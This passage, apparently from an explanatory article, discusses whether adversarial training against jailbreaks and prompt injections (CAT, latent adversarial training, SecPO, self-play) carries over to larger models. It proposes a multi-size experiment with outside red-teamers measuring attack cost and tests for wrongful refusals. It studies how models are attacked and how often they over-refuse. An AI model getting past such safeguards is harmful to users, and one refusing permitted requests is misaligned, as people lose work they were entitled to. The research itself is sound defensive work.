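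Only the 8-billion-weight run is adversarial training, since the larger model just learned from the attack data that run produced. The result suggests that developers could search for attacks on a small model and train a bigger one on them. But 27 billion weights is still about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5.5, and Chen, Peng and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning and left reasoning models for future work. SecPO also doesn't address jailbreaks. For those, the largest models trained by the academic methods described so far have 14 billion weights.

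### An experiment that would settle the question

The earlier proposal for testing unfamiliar attacks compared several defences on one base model. To learn about scale, researchers would have to repeat that comparison at several sizes. They could use one family of open-weight reasoning models with, say, 8, 70 and 800 billion weights, starting from checkpoints that had not yet had safety training. At each size they would train five versions:

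- one with ordinary refusal training only;
- one with CAT;
- one with latent adversarial training;
- one with a text search like SecPO's, aimed at jailbreaks as well as injections;
- one with self-play like that of Liu and colleagues.

Every version would get the same harmful requests and the same number of tuning runs. All five would then go through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and tool use, because later training reduced Tülu 3's safety. The researchers would test each version with reasoning on and off.

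An outside team, such as Davies's, would receive the finished models and choose its own attacks. It would record how much work it took to reach a set success rate on each version. If $C_m(n)$ is that cost for method $m$ on a model of size $n$, and $C_0(n)$ is the cost for refusal training alone, the number to watch is

$$G_m(n) = \frac{C_m(n)}{C_0(n)}.$$

Dividing by $C_0$ removes any advantage a larger model has without adversarial training. If CAT made attacks ten times as costly at 8 billion weights but only 1.2 times as costly at 800 billion, its early results would not have carried over. If the ratio held steady or rose with model size, developers who dismissed the method because it was tested on small models would have been wrong.

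The usefulness tests would need far more than 40 harmless requests. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 requests per version. The tests should include blunt commands, fiction and alarming vocabulary, because the small models went wrong on these. The researchers should also measure coding, mathematics and multi-step tool use, and check whether a trained model no longer reasons before it refuses.

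A large developer could afford the training. If SecPO's compute grows in proportion to model size, its search on a model with 800 billion weights would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $86,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus fees for the attacking and judging models. On the same assumption, CAT would need only about 100 GPU-hours, since it takes under one for a 7-billion-weight model. Repeated tuning runs and months of paid attackers would cost more, so most academic groups couldn't afford the full experiment, though any company that trains frontier models could.
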